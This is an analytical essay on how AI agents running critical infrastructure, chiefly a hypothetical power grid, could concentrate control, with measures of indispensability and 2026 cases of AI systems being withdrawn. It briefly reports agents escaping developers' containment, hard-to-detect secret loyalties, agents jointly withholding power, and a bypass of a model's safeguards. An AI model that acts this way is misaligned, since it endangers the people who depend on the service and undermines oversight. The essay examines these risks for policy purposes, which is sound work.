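Someone who wants to misuse an institution usually needs a lot of help. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders of projects this large have to persuade their workers that the work is at least acceptable. A small group with enough capable AI agents could act without persuading a workforce, and 80,000 Hours fears that such a group could even seize control of a government.

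Suppose the region's governor orders the 20 dispatch engineers on the rota to cut off towns that voted for the opposition. The order works only if all 20 obey, and each has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If 20 copies of one model replace the engineers, and the model also has a 10% chance of refusing but every copy gives the same answer, the chance that all 20 obey rises to 90%.

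This calculation depends heavily on how many people the governor needs. If any 15 of the 20 engineers are enough, the order succeeds about 99% of the time, so refusals hardly matter. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about coups, which a few battalions have sometimes carried out by persuading other forces not to intervene. Many officials have also obeyed terrible orders. Human refusal does offer protection, but it may not be reliable.

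Copies of a model could even refuse illegal orders more reliably than people. If developers trained the dispatch agents to reject them and the agents did so 99% of the time, the governor would nearly always fail. However, whoever trains the agents decides which orders they will refuse, and 80,000 Hours warns that outsiders might find a secret loyalty very hard to detect. The protection would then depend on a few developers instead of a large staff.

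AI would remove more opportunities for people to refuse in some institutions than in others. It would remove few at the Fed, where no clerk approves each of Fedwire's roughly 887,000 daily transfers. Replacing soldiers would remove far more, because an army still depends on the cooperation of thousands of them. Agents will also need people to repair power stations and build computers for some time. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) goes further and rejects the idea that advanced AI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If that is right, some people will remain in a position to refuse, although perhaps not when a dispatch agent cuts off a town.

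### Whether the company or the state is the real holder

Perhaps human institutions still control the resources that AI agents manage. A developer can retrain its model, a utility can cancel its contract and a government can order both to stop. On this view, "AI control" is a misleading name for control by these institutions, and the danger is not new.

Von Thun, in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, makes this case about personal agents, such as those that shop or answer email for their users. An agent that knows someone's preferences and can use their bank account and calendar is much harder to leave than a chatbot. Large companies are also building agents into products that people already use, such as Google's search engine and Microsoft's office software. Von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, acknowledges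 that the market is still competitive but concludes that a few companies could come to control how people use the internet. A utility that had built its control room around one company's agents could be locked in for similar reasons, and a region's power is far more critical than a household's shopping.

How much control the company has depends on the time available. Suppose the company that develops the region's shared model needs a week to retrain it. Over a year, the company has a great deal of control because it can change how the agents behave, but on the night of a shortage it has very little, and the agents' outputs determine which hospital gets power. The company and the agents can therefore both control the same resource over different periods.

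A company also has to know that something is wrong. In the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI, whose agents were responsible, detected unusual activity on 19 July and then connected it to the incident, according to IBTimes UK. By late August, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also announced serious failures to contain their agents, according to an event notice from the Institute for Law & AI, LawAI (2026). These cases show that a developer can temporarily lose practical control of agents over which it has legal authority, but not that the loss is permanent. OpenAI's agents were in an internal test and provided no essential service, so the company could stop them without harming people who depended on them.

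Even if the objection is right, control is still concentrated, and may be more concentrated than it appeared. If the developer is the real holder in the region, agents A, B and D count as one holder with 95 of the 120 units. Von Thun's remedies suit that situation: competition law, rules that let customers switch suppliers easily, and a duty for agents to serve their users. They would also help with faulty agents, because a utility that can easily switch suppliers can get rid of a bad agent more quickly.

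### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would expect firms and regulators to stop things from going this far. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. Developers first have to turn a new capability into a useful product. People then have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous.

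*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a follow-up by Narayanan and Kapoor, uses medicine as an example. A majority of American doctors in one survey used AI, but this included tasks such as typing up dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Malpractice law, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices discourage doctors from handing over their decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control AI systems without first ensuring that the systems share human values. They argue that many limits on AI should lie outside the software, where a more capable model can't remove them.

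British finance currently fits their view well, since only 2% of surveyed firms reported agents with broad autonomy. Programmers fit it less well because they increasingly let agents act without approval, but mistakes in programming are usually easier to correct. This suggests that, so far, people delegate first where errors are tolerable.

It is much harder to know how long this will last. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. Early figures can't settle the dispute. The British share would reach 64% in five years if it doubled every year, but 7% if it rose by one percentage point a year. After the first year, the two paths would be only one point apart.

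Narayanan and Kapoor are also less confident about limits on delegation than their critics sometimes suppose. They do not want a person to approve every action, because they expect that person either to approve actions without checking them or to lose out to a faster, less safe competitor. They prefer audits, automatic cut-offs and strict limits on what each system can access. These controls are sensible, but somebody has to require them. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) describes the American government as struggling with ordinary policymaking, and lists power grids among the systems that lack adequate defences against cyberattack. If that description is accurate, regulators may not limit delegation in time.

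Slow adoption also has drawbacks. The guide uses air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, as its example of how hard it is to modernise. The November outage began while a contractor was replacing part of that old network. A system with people in charge can still be fragile, and its failures give managers a reason to automate it.

One way to limit delegation would be to require approval in advance. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes requiring the US executive branch to get Congress's consent before using AI in certain high-risk ways. It argues that Congress can't foresee every design choice and write a rule for it, but shouldn't simply trust the executive either. Requiring consent would restore some of the slowness that protects people from sudden changes at the Fed. But it could also delay a safer system, and members of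 Congress might approve whatever the executive recommends.

Kapoor and Narayanan distrust extraordinary government measures, meaning those that act before any harm has occurred, restrict people who are not directly responsible for it, or bypass normal lawmaking. A law that stopped utilities from giving an agent sole authority over a region's power would be extraordinary only because it acts before harm occurs. It would apply to the organisations that create the danger, and a legislature could pass it in the usual way. So someone could accept most of their view and still support a limit on concentrated control. The defence they prefer, resilience, already involves spreading protection across society so that it doesn't depend on a single chokepoint.

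### Many agents instead of a few

Spreading control among more agents seems like the natural remedy. In the region's emergency, agents A, B and C can each cause a shortage alone by withholding their power. If ten agents controlled 12 units each, losing any one would leave 108 units, more than the 100 the region needs, so at least two would have to fail or refuse at the same time to cause a shortage. Anyone who wanted to use the agents against the public would also need control of at least two, which restores a little of the protection that comes from needing other people's help.

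But every additional agent gives attackers another target. Suppose each agent has a 2% chance per year of being captured, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is captured in a year rises from 2% with a single agent to 18% with ten. The region can cope if a captured agent can only withhold its own 12 units. But if that agent can damage the shared power lines and black out everyone, dividing control has made a total blackout nine times as likely. Whether dispersal helps therefore depends on how much harm one agent can do outside its own share.

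Dispersal can also make responsibility harder to establish. After the FAA outage, L3Harris said it had asked the routers' manufacturer, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, to change their software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise told the Associated Press that it had received no such request. With ten agents from ten suppliers, investigators could face many more such disputes, and a regulator with a fixed budget would have a tenth of the time to inspect each agent. Agents can also react to one another in ways nobody planned, as the four did when they all held back power.

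Optimists and pessimists also disagree about agents that have goals of their own. Optimists expect many such agents to restrain one another, much as rival companies do, because conflict uses up resources and an agent that owns property has a reason to support laws against theft. Pessimists answer that the agents could cooperate in ways that harm people, and that people whose work was no longer worth much would have little to bargain with. Borah's game, in which the shared pool lasted longer among equals than under a king, modestly supports the optimists, but it can't show how powerful agents would treat people.

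80,000 Hours also concedes that concentrating power could reduce other risks from AI. For example, a few well-guarded systems may be harder to misuse than thousands of poorly guarded ones. For a power grid, the most promising arrangement is probably several agents running on different models, each with strict limits on what it can affect and each able to work if the others stop. This would cost more than a single system, and small utilities might be unable to run it well.

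### Disagreements about facts and about values

Many of these disputes are about facts. A utility can measure how long its staff need to take over, and engineers can test whether one captured agent could bring down the whole grid. Surveys can track how much authority firms delegate. Other factual questions are much harder to study in advance, such as whether staff would refuse an abusive order or whether competition will eventually overcome regulators' caution.

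People who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about what to do. Suppose errors by human dispatchers kill 10 people every year, while AI agents would kill nobody in 99 years out of 100 and 500 people in the remaining year, an average of 5 a year. Someone who wants to minimise expected deaths would choose the agents. Someone who thinks a society should accept more expected deaths to avoid large disasters might keep the dispatchers. Further measurement would not settle their disagreement.

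People also differ on whether it matters that a human decides. Bedford's appearance before Congress did not restore any cancelled flights, but some people think those who control an essential service owe the public an explanation, even when it changes nothing. Others care mainly about whether the service works. Similarly, if a company's private owner and an AI agent would allocate electricity in the same way, some people would see no difference, while others would prefer the owner because they could at least vote for a candidate who promised to regulate the company.

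## Measuring whether a system is indispensable

Operators may keep a faulty AI agent running if they cannot do without it, so they should find out beforehand how indispensable it is. That depends on how badly people need what the agent provides and how soon they could get it another way.

### Power as dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson built a theory of power from similar quantities. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to calling anyone powerful without specifying over whom, because the same person may dominate one acquaintance and obey another. The basic equation is

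P_AB = D_BA

where P_AB is A's power over B, and D_BA is B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants something that A can provide or withhold. It falls if B can get the same thing elsewhere, after allowing for the cost of the alternative. Emerson gave no exact formula for combining the two and left that to empirical research.

An agent can be indispensable to some of its users and a convenience to the rest. In the region, a hospital that cannot run its operating theatres without agent A's power depends heavily on A, while an office that also gets its power from A but can send its staff home depends on it much less.

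Emerson defines A's power over B as the resistance from B that A could overcome. By this definition, the leverage that the region's agents have over their operators counts as power even if nobody ever uses it.

Dependence is usually mutual. For example, the company that supplies agent A needs the utility's fees. Emerson measures the stronger party's advantage as the difference between the parties' power over each other and lists four ways to reduce it. The weaker party can want the service less or find other sources. The stronger party can come to want more from the weaker one or lose its own alternatives, for example because its customers join together. Hospitals could install more efficient equipment, buy generators or bargain jointly with A's supplier. Bargaining puts pressure on the company, but it affects the software only if the software's goals also depend on something the hospitals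 can withhold.

Emerson's equation compares two parties at a time. *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971) looks at whole organisations and attributes a department's power to how well it copes with uncertainty, how hard it is to replace and how central it is to other departments' work.

Centrality matters because the amount of power an agent controls can understate how much the system depends on it. Suppose A, B and C all wait for a demand forecast from D before they act. D controls only 20 of the 120 units, but if it fails, all four stop. Uncertainty also matters, because if demand never changed, a fixed timetable could replace the agents.

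The evidence for the theory is reasonable but limited to human departments. In a short 1989 memoir, *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, Hickson says his team tested it in small breweries and packaging factories and got clear results. *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power* (Saunders, 1990) found partial support for a modified version among 54 administrators at five universities. *Beyond Dyadic Exchange* (Astley and Zajac, 1990) concluded that a department's power comes from its place in the whole flow of work, which comparing departments in pairs misses. For AI agents, the theory is most useful as a list of things to measure.

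### The pivotal test

Electricity regulators already measure how hard it is to do without a supplier. A supplier is pivotal if the others cannot meet demand without it. The residual supply index for supplier *i* is

RSI_i = (total capacity − capacity of supplier *i*) / demand

If the index is below 1, the supplier is pivotal. In the region's emergency, the agents control 120 units and people need 100.

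| Agent | Units it controls | Units left without it | Index if demand is 100 | Index if demand is 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 75 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| B | 30 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| C | 25 | 95 | 0.95 | 1.58 |
| D | 20 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.67 |

A, B and C are each pivotal during the emergency. D is not, but losing it would leave only just enough power to meet demand. If demand falls to 60, even A is no longer pivotal, with an index of 1.25, though it still controls 37.5% of the power. An agent's share of the power is therefore not enough to determine whether people could manage without it.

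In California's electricity market, a supplier with a small market share was indispensable at peak demand. Sheffrin (2002), in *Predicting Market Power Using the Residual Supply Index*, calculated the index for the state's grid operator, the California ISO. In the peak hour of 2002, suppliers could provide 49,474 megawatts, and demand, including reserves, was 48,070. The largest supplier had 4,424 megawatts, about 9% of the total. Without it, the other suppliers could meet only 94% of demand, which is an index of 0.94. A common rule at the time raised concern only about suppliers with at least 20% of the market.

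Sheffrin preferred the index to a yes-or-no test because a supplier can often raise prices even when it is only close to being pivotal. The presentation suggested, as a basis for discussion, that the index should be above 1.1 for at least 95% of the hours in a year. In 2000, five suppliers each had an index below 1.1 in about 20 to 23% of hours. In a simulation with 5,050 megawatts of extra capacity, these shares fell to between 4 and 6%. California ISO's *2025 annual report on market issues and performance* (2026) found the day-ahead market more competitive than in any of the previous three years, partly because of growing battery capacity.

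A supplier can also become indispensable because others leave the market. In Germany, the closure of coal and other power plants has made the remaining ones indispensable more often, as Andreas Mundt, the head of the Bundeskartellamt, the competition authority, explains in Bundesnetzagentur's *Monitoring Report 2025* (2025). The Bundeskartellamt treats a producer as probably dominant if it is indispensable in more than 5% of the year's hours. According to its *Marktmachtbericht 2024/25* (2026), RWE is well above this threshold, LEAG is above it and EnBW is just below it.

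The 5% threshold would be dangerous as a safety rule. Suppose the region needs 100 units for 100 hours a year and 60 units the rest of the time. A is then pivotal for only 1.1% of the year, well under the German threshold, but those are the hours when people most need power. Sheffrin criticised another American test as too strict because a supplier could fail it because of a single peak hour. That objection is fair if the concern is high prices, since a few expensive hours do limited damage. But one hour without power can be fatal in a hospital, so a safety test should use the worst hour.

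Those hours may also be predictable. Cezanne, Wissler and colleagues (2026), in *Marktmacht am Strommarkt*, a parliamentary question from Germany's Left party, point out that under some conditions producers can forecast, at least 24 hours ahead, when they will be indispensable, and could use this to raise prices. Someone planning to misuse agent A could wait for a cold night, but the region's operators could use the same forecast to call in extra engineers beforehand.

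Sheffrin's version of the index subtracts only the capacity that a supplier is free to withhold, leaving out power it has already promised under contract. The region could also leave out power that A has no authority to withhold. If separate equipment kept 30 of A's 45 units flowing whatever A did, A could withhold only 15. Its index would rise from 0.75 to 1.05, and A would no longer be pivotal, even though the region had added no generating capacity.

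Several suppliers can be pivotal together even when none is pivotal alone. California ISO's *System Market Power Analysis* (2019) tests for this by subtracting the capacity of the whole group. If demand is 60 units, losing A and D together would leave only 55. If A, B and D count as one supplier because they share a base model, their index is 0.42 at that demand and 0.25 in the emergency.

The index also ignores bottlenecks inside the network, as Sheffrin acknowledges. If only D's power lines reach the hospital, the hospital cannot do without D, even though D's index is 1.00. Nor does the index account for how long replacement takes. If engineers could take over A's 45 units within ten minutes, losing the agent would hardly matter, but its index would still be 0.75.

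### Replacement time and tolerance time

Substitution time is how long it takes to replace a system, or to do its work by hand, at an acceptable level. Tolerance time is how long users can go without the service before serious harm begins. A simple measure of indispensability is

harm gap = substitution time − tolerance time

with a minimum of zero. The engineers need 12 hours and the hospitals' reserves last 8, so the gap is four hours.

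The gap differs between users. A patient at home whose ventilator battery lasts three hours has a gap of nine hours, and an office that can close for two days has none. An average across all users would hide the patient's gap. The tolerance time can also change quickly. If an earlier outage has used six hours of the hospitals' reserves, only two remain, and the gap grows to ten hours.

Who goes short also depends on which agents stop. Suppose the hospitals need 30 units and always get power first. If A fails, the other agents still have 75 units, so the hospitals lose nothing while offices and homes go short. If A, B and D fail together, C has only 25 units, and the hospitals are 5 short until the engineers take over. Both measures are needed, because the pivotal test gives the amount of power missing and the harm gap gives how long someone has to manage without it.

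British financial regulators already use a version of tolerance time. They require firms to identify their important services, set an "impact tolerance" for the most disruption each service can have, and stay within it even in severe but plausible conditions. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, applies this to AI and sorts systems by what would happen if a firm lost them:

- A system is substitutable if the firm could switch to another model or provider with acceptable time and effort.
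- It is degradable if the firm could fall back on something simpler, such as staff or fixed rules, within the impact tolerance.
- It is irreducible if no fallback would work.

The region's agents are irreducible by this standard because the fallback takes 12 hours, which exceeds the 8-hour tolerance. Four more hours of fuel would make them degradable. Shelby considers these classes alongside how critical the service is, and calls a system that is both critical and irreducible "the danger zone". The classification relies on judgement, and Shelby leaves a numerical score based on time and effort for future work. The harm gap is a crude version of such a score.

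Shelby's most important warning is about when to start timing a failure, because AI systems often fail without stopping. For example, a model that assesses loan applications may keep answering on time while its decisions get steadily worse, and a firm that only monitors outages will not notice. Suppose the region's agents report normal service while the hospitals run on their reserves, and three hours pass before the control room notices. The takeover starts three hours late, and the gap grows from four hours to seven. Shelby therefore recommends setting limits on errors as well as outages, and deciding in advance how many errors count as a failure.

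### Official tests in European finance

The EU uses numerical tests to help judge whether a technology supplier is indispensable to banks, insurers and other financial firms. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024), supervisors first check whether the supplier passes every test in the table, counting only services that support the firms' "critical or important functions".

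| What supervisors check | Threshold |
|---|---|
| How widely firms use the supplier (sub-criteria 1.1 and 1.2) | At least 10% of the firms of one type, holding at least 10% of that type's assets |
| Systemically important banks among its users (2.1) | One globally important bank, or three other important banks, or one of those with an importance score above 3,000 |
| Other systemically important users (2.2) | One securities depository, clearing house, trading venue or trade repository, or three firms of other types |
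| How hard it is to replace (4.1 and 4.2) | At least 10% of the firms of one type have no alternative with enough capacity, or would find it "highly difficult" to move |

In the second step, supervisors use their judgement to assess how badly firms would suffer if the service stopped, how critical it is to their work, whether its most important users depend on one another and whether real alternatives exist. They also check for shared subcontractors, which could reveal that several suppliers rely on one AI model.

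These rules resemble the theories of Emerson and Hickson, since they cover need, alternatives and centrality. But the replacement test counts firms and ignores their size. Suppose 15 of 200 banks have no alternative to a supplier, and those 15 hold 60% of all bank assets. They are only 7.5% of the banks, which is below the test's 10% threshold. The supplier therefore fails the test if every other bank could easily move and no other type of firm reaches the threshold. The test also sets no limit on how long a move may take. A bank that needs six months to move may report that moving is merely inconvenient, although it could not survive a week without the service.

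Britain relies more on judgement. Under HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024), the Treasury can designate a supplier only if its failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how important the services are and the number and type of firms that use them. The Bank of England's *The Regulators’ approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024) adds other factors, including whether alternative suppliers have enough capacity and how hard it would be to move a service "in a timely manner". It sets no percentage thresholds. Regulators can therefore take account of 15 very large banks, but suppliers find it harder to predict whether they will be designated.

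The first four British designations took effect on 13 July 2026. They cover the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Regulators can now collect information from these companies, test their resilience and enforce rules on the services that matter to the financial system. Designation does not mean a company's services are unsafe, as the minister responsible told Parliament's Treasury Committee, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

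*Government announces first critical third party designations* (Financial Institutions News, 2026) reports that the committee had recommended designating AI providers as well as cloud providers. None of the first four designated providers is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, although Google and Microsoft also develop AI models. National Law Review reports that European supervisors had designated 19 suppliers by July. Their list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no specialist AI developer.

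This does not prove that banks could easily do without AI models. British officials began monitoring banks' reliance on cloud companies in 2018 and made the first designations eight years later. Even with the law in place, the Treasury expects each decision to take about six months, and a bank can come to depend on a new model faster than that. The regulators try to identify suppliers that may qualify in future. They can also examine the companies that designated suppliers rely on, so they could examine an AI developer whose model banks use through a designated cloud company without first designating the developer.

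### The American debate

The American debate is about whether to make the whole AI industry a critical infrastructure sector, alongside the existing 16. In August 2026 the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation called for this in a report by Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov. They argue that many public and private services rely on a handful of models, so one attack could disrupt several sectors at once (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). They want the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which already manages eight sectors, to lead the government's work on cyber threats to AI.

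Designation would give AI companies free security software, threat information and help after an attack. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that the government will eventually cover at least the most advanced models, perhaps through an existing sector such as information technology. But Hayden pointed out that the space and cloud industries have made similar requests, and he expected government departments to fight over who should lead.

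Even supporters disagree about what designation should involve. SC Media's September commentary *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* argues that the government should act before a catastrophic attack but should not use designation as a "regulatory hammer" that slows adoption. It recommends that companies and agencies concentrate on recovering quickly from attacks.

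In November, House Republicans proposed narrower measures. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that one bill would write into law the Department of Homeland Security's existing responsibility for the information technology sector. Another would have CISA help civilian agencies see which AI agents run on their networks, limit each agent's access, and shut agents off if necessary.

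An inventory of AI agents would help more with measuring indispensability than designating a new AI sector would. The nonprofit's definition of the sector covers every organisation whose main purpose is developing, training, deploying or operating AI, so it could include a company that makes a chatbot for restaurant bookings. It might not include a utility that runs its grid with an AI agent, because the utility's main purpose is supplying electricity. An agency that knows what each agent controls can ask how long its staff could work without that agent. Designation might also encourage dependence if free protection makes AI services look safer to rely on but leaves users without a substitute.

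### "Indispensable" in competition law

EU competition law has a stricter test of indispensability, which serves a different purpose. In the *Bronner* case of 1998, the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice held that refusing access could be an abuse of a dominant position only if, among other conditions, the publisher had no actual or potential substitute for the network. The publisher could still use the post, shops and kiosks, even if they were less convenient. It would also have had to show that a second network would be unviable even for newspapers with as many readers as the rival's, not just for its own small newspaper.

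The region's agents would probably not count as indispensable under this test. Another company could develop a dispatch agent, perhaps within a year, and engineers can already do the work by hand in 12 hours. A market can stay competitive during a year's wait for a substitute, but the hospitals have only 8 hours. Conversely, a delivery network might be indispensable to a rival publisher even if late newspapers would cause no one serious harm.

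The German pivotal test fits the region better because it tests whether supply can meet demand in a particular hour. But its legal consequences are limited. A dominant producer may not hold back power to raise prices, but this ban does not stop it from becoming more indispensable. Mundt therefore wanted to limit each bidder to 10% of the capacity in tenders for new power plants. Cezanne and colleagues report that RWE and LEAG won ten of the eleven awards in the first tender, in November 2026.

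### Backups, hidden dependence and fading skills

All these measures rely on claims about backups that may be untested. Suppose the region's emergency plan lists a takeover time of 7 hours, which would leave no gap. The operators then hold five drills, which take 6, 7, 8, 9 and 30 hours. The last takes so long because a password has expired and the only engineer who knows the old system is away. The hospitals would have kept their power in the first three drills, lost it for an hour in the fourth and lost it for 22 hours in the fifth. The average takeover time of 12 hours would give a gap of four hours, which matches none of these outcomes.

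Drills have limits too. Operators will not want to switch off the agents on a cold night, so they will probably practise in mild weather, when demand is 60 and mistakes matter less. These drills would test whether the engineers remember the procedure, but not whether they can ration power when there isn't enough. The withdrawals of Claude models in 2026 are useful evidence because users had to manage without a system they were relying on.

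Shelby calls a backup "fictional" if the firm has let the old process disappear, as when a bank replaces its fixed rules for monitoring transactions with an AI model and then retires the rules. In another example, a firm uses an AI assistant to answer customer questions and keeps enough call-centre staff to take over. The assistant is degradable for now, but it may become irreducible if the firm cuts those staff to save money, even if the software stays the same. Because the savings come from removing the protection, managers have a reason not to look closely.

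Dependence can also be hidden in the supply chain. Shelby notes that AI often arrives inside a product a firm has bought and doesn't appear in the firm's records of what its services rely on. In the region, the engineers might plan to take over using scheduling software that runs on the same base model as A, B and D. They would appear to have a manual backup, but a fault in the model would disable the backup too. The utility can find this out only if its suppliers disclose which models they use and report any changes.

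Indispensability can grow even if the agents stay the same. If the engineers get no practice and their takeover time keeps rising by two hours a year, it will reach 16 hours in two years. The gap will have doubled from four hours to eight, although the agents control no more power and their residual supply indices haven't changed. A utility that measured the gap only when it installed the agents would miss this increase. Regular drills would reveal it and give the engineers some of the practice they had lost.

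## What happened when AI systems were withdrawn in 2026

In 2026 the US government twice forced people to stop using Anthropic's AI models. The Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude from its systems. In June, an export-control order led Anthropic to shut off two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer within hours. Both events give some evidence of how long users need to replace an AI system, though nobody designed either as a test.

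### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In February Claude was one of two large language models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the only one that matched the leading commercial models, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026). Analysts used it to sort through large amounts of intelligence, many of them through the defence company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone footage and other data. The BBC reports that Claude and other language models processed this data for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Officials also used the technology to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors.

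The Pentagon's leaders did not notice how much they relied on Claude until January. After US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic calls the question routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, feared that the company might cut off access or that the model might refuse to work during a mission. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) quotes him describing the department as "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative". Anthropic would not allow the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon rejected any limits beyond the law.

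Just before the ban, people familiar with the dispute told Defense One that replacing Claude could take from three months to a year or longer. Staff would have to change how they fed data into the models, rework how they shared it with intelligence agencies that also used Claude, and check that the new models performed as expected. The Pentagon was reportedly still asking its commands how much they used Anthropic's products.

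On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the ban and gave the department six months to comply. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the military kept using Claude in the war. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, issued the written order on 6 March. According to CBS News, it covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that Davies could exempt critical work where "no viable alternative exists".

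Michael said on 17 March that disruption from the change would be "minimal" because OpenAI's models were already running and people worked with the leading models in very similar ways (Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic* (2026)). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, was more cautious, estimating that it would take more than a month even to start replacing the products that forces were using in Iran (Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).

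In a Reuters report that Military Times published in March, contractors and staff described the replacement work as harder. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a new system to replace an existing one could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor said only that recertification could take months. Some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand, using tools such as Microsoft Excel. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven because developers had used Claude Code to build some of its prompts and automated workflows.

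| Date in 2026 | Days since the announcement | What the Pentagon reported |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March | 18 | OpenAI's models in use, with Google's to follow |
| 15 June | 108 | At least two-thirds of AI workflows moved off Claude |
| 10 September | 195 | About 90% of the classified work moved |
| 5 October | 220 | All use of Anthropic's products ended |

The June figure comes from Fortune (2026) and the September figure from Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. They may not count the same things, since the June figure covers "AI workflows" and the September figure covers classified systems. If they are roughly comparable, the last third of the work took about as long as the first two-thirds.

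Accounts conflict on whether Maven had stopped using Claude. Michael said in September that the department had moved all of its Maven and Palantir work "months ago" and would finish the rest by the end of the month. But several people told the BBC that in the week before the Pentagon's October statement, Claude was still part of Maven and the department was still using it in operations against Iran. Both accounts could be true if Palantir had moved the main system while some units kept older workflows, but neither Michael nor the BBC's sources gave enough detail to confirm this. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such models "are not just plug and play".

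### Why seven months is a poor estimate

The 220 days measure how long the Pentagon took to stop using Claude, not how long it took to have a working substitute. Claude stayed available throughout, so if every office could have replaced it in two months but a few waited until the deadline, the department would still have taken seven months.

The deadline also moved. The BBC could not explain why the Pentagon missed its original August date, but Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes memos that account for most of the delay. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August. Davies's first memo allowed 180 days from 6 March, and a second, nearly identical memo restarted the count on 2 April, which moved the deadline to 29 September. The Air Force didn't issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until 21 May. By then more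 than a quarter of the 180 days had passed, and that time doesn't measure how hard Claude was to replace.

Users had reasons both to delay and to hurry. Military Times reported that some Pentagon staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they preferred Claude and were still building workflows with it. Others expected Anthropic and the government to settle. But one official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Changing tools during the war was risky, though newer models from rival companies made the change easier. Michael said in September that Maven's users liked the latest ChatGPT better than Claude. He may be right, but he was in charge of the move and had predicted that it would go well.

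Seven months could also be too short, because installing another model doesn't guarantee that people can do the work acceptably again. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to features missing from the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison doesn't show what Maven's analysts lost. But it shows that staff can work far more slowly even with access to leading models.

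A reasonable estimate is weeks for simple tasks and several months for work that developers had built into Maven. Saunders's forecast of 12 to 18 months was too long for the removal, but it may still be right for full certification, since the Pentagon rushed the change and hasn't published how thoroughly it checked each replacement.

The finishing date also doesn't reflect the hidden dependence that Shelby warns about. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August, but some contractors might not know which of their applications relied on Claude. Even listing the dependencies could therefore be slow, and in a sudden shutdown some users would discover a dependency only when something stopped working.

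Michael's prediction of minimal disruption concerned a different event from the alarm in January. In January the fear was that Claude would stop during a mission, when users might be able to wait only minutes. In March the department had six months to prepare. A federal appeals court relied on the danger of a sudden stop when it upheld the Pentagon's action against Anthropic by two votes to one on 25 September. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority worried about AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The phase-out did not test this, because Claude never stopped without warning.

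### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June shutdown was much faster. Anthropic had released both models, Fable and Mythos, on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos was for defensive cybersecurity, and only a small number of trusted partners had it. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards.

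Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the order as 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. NDTV reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, but the company's statement gives no such limit. Anthropic posted a notice on its status page at 8:50 pm, about three and a half hours after the order, and IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) copied it.

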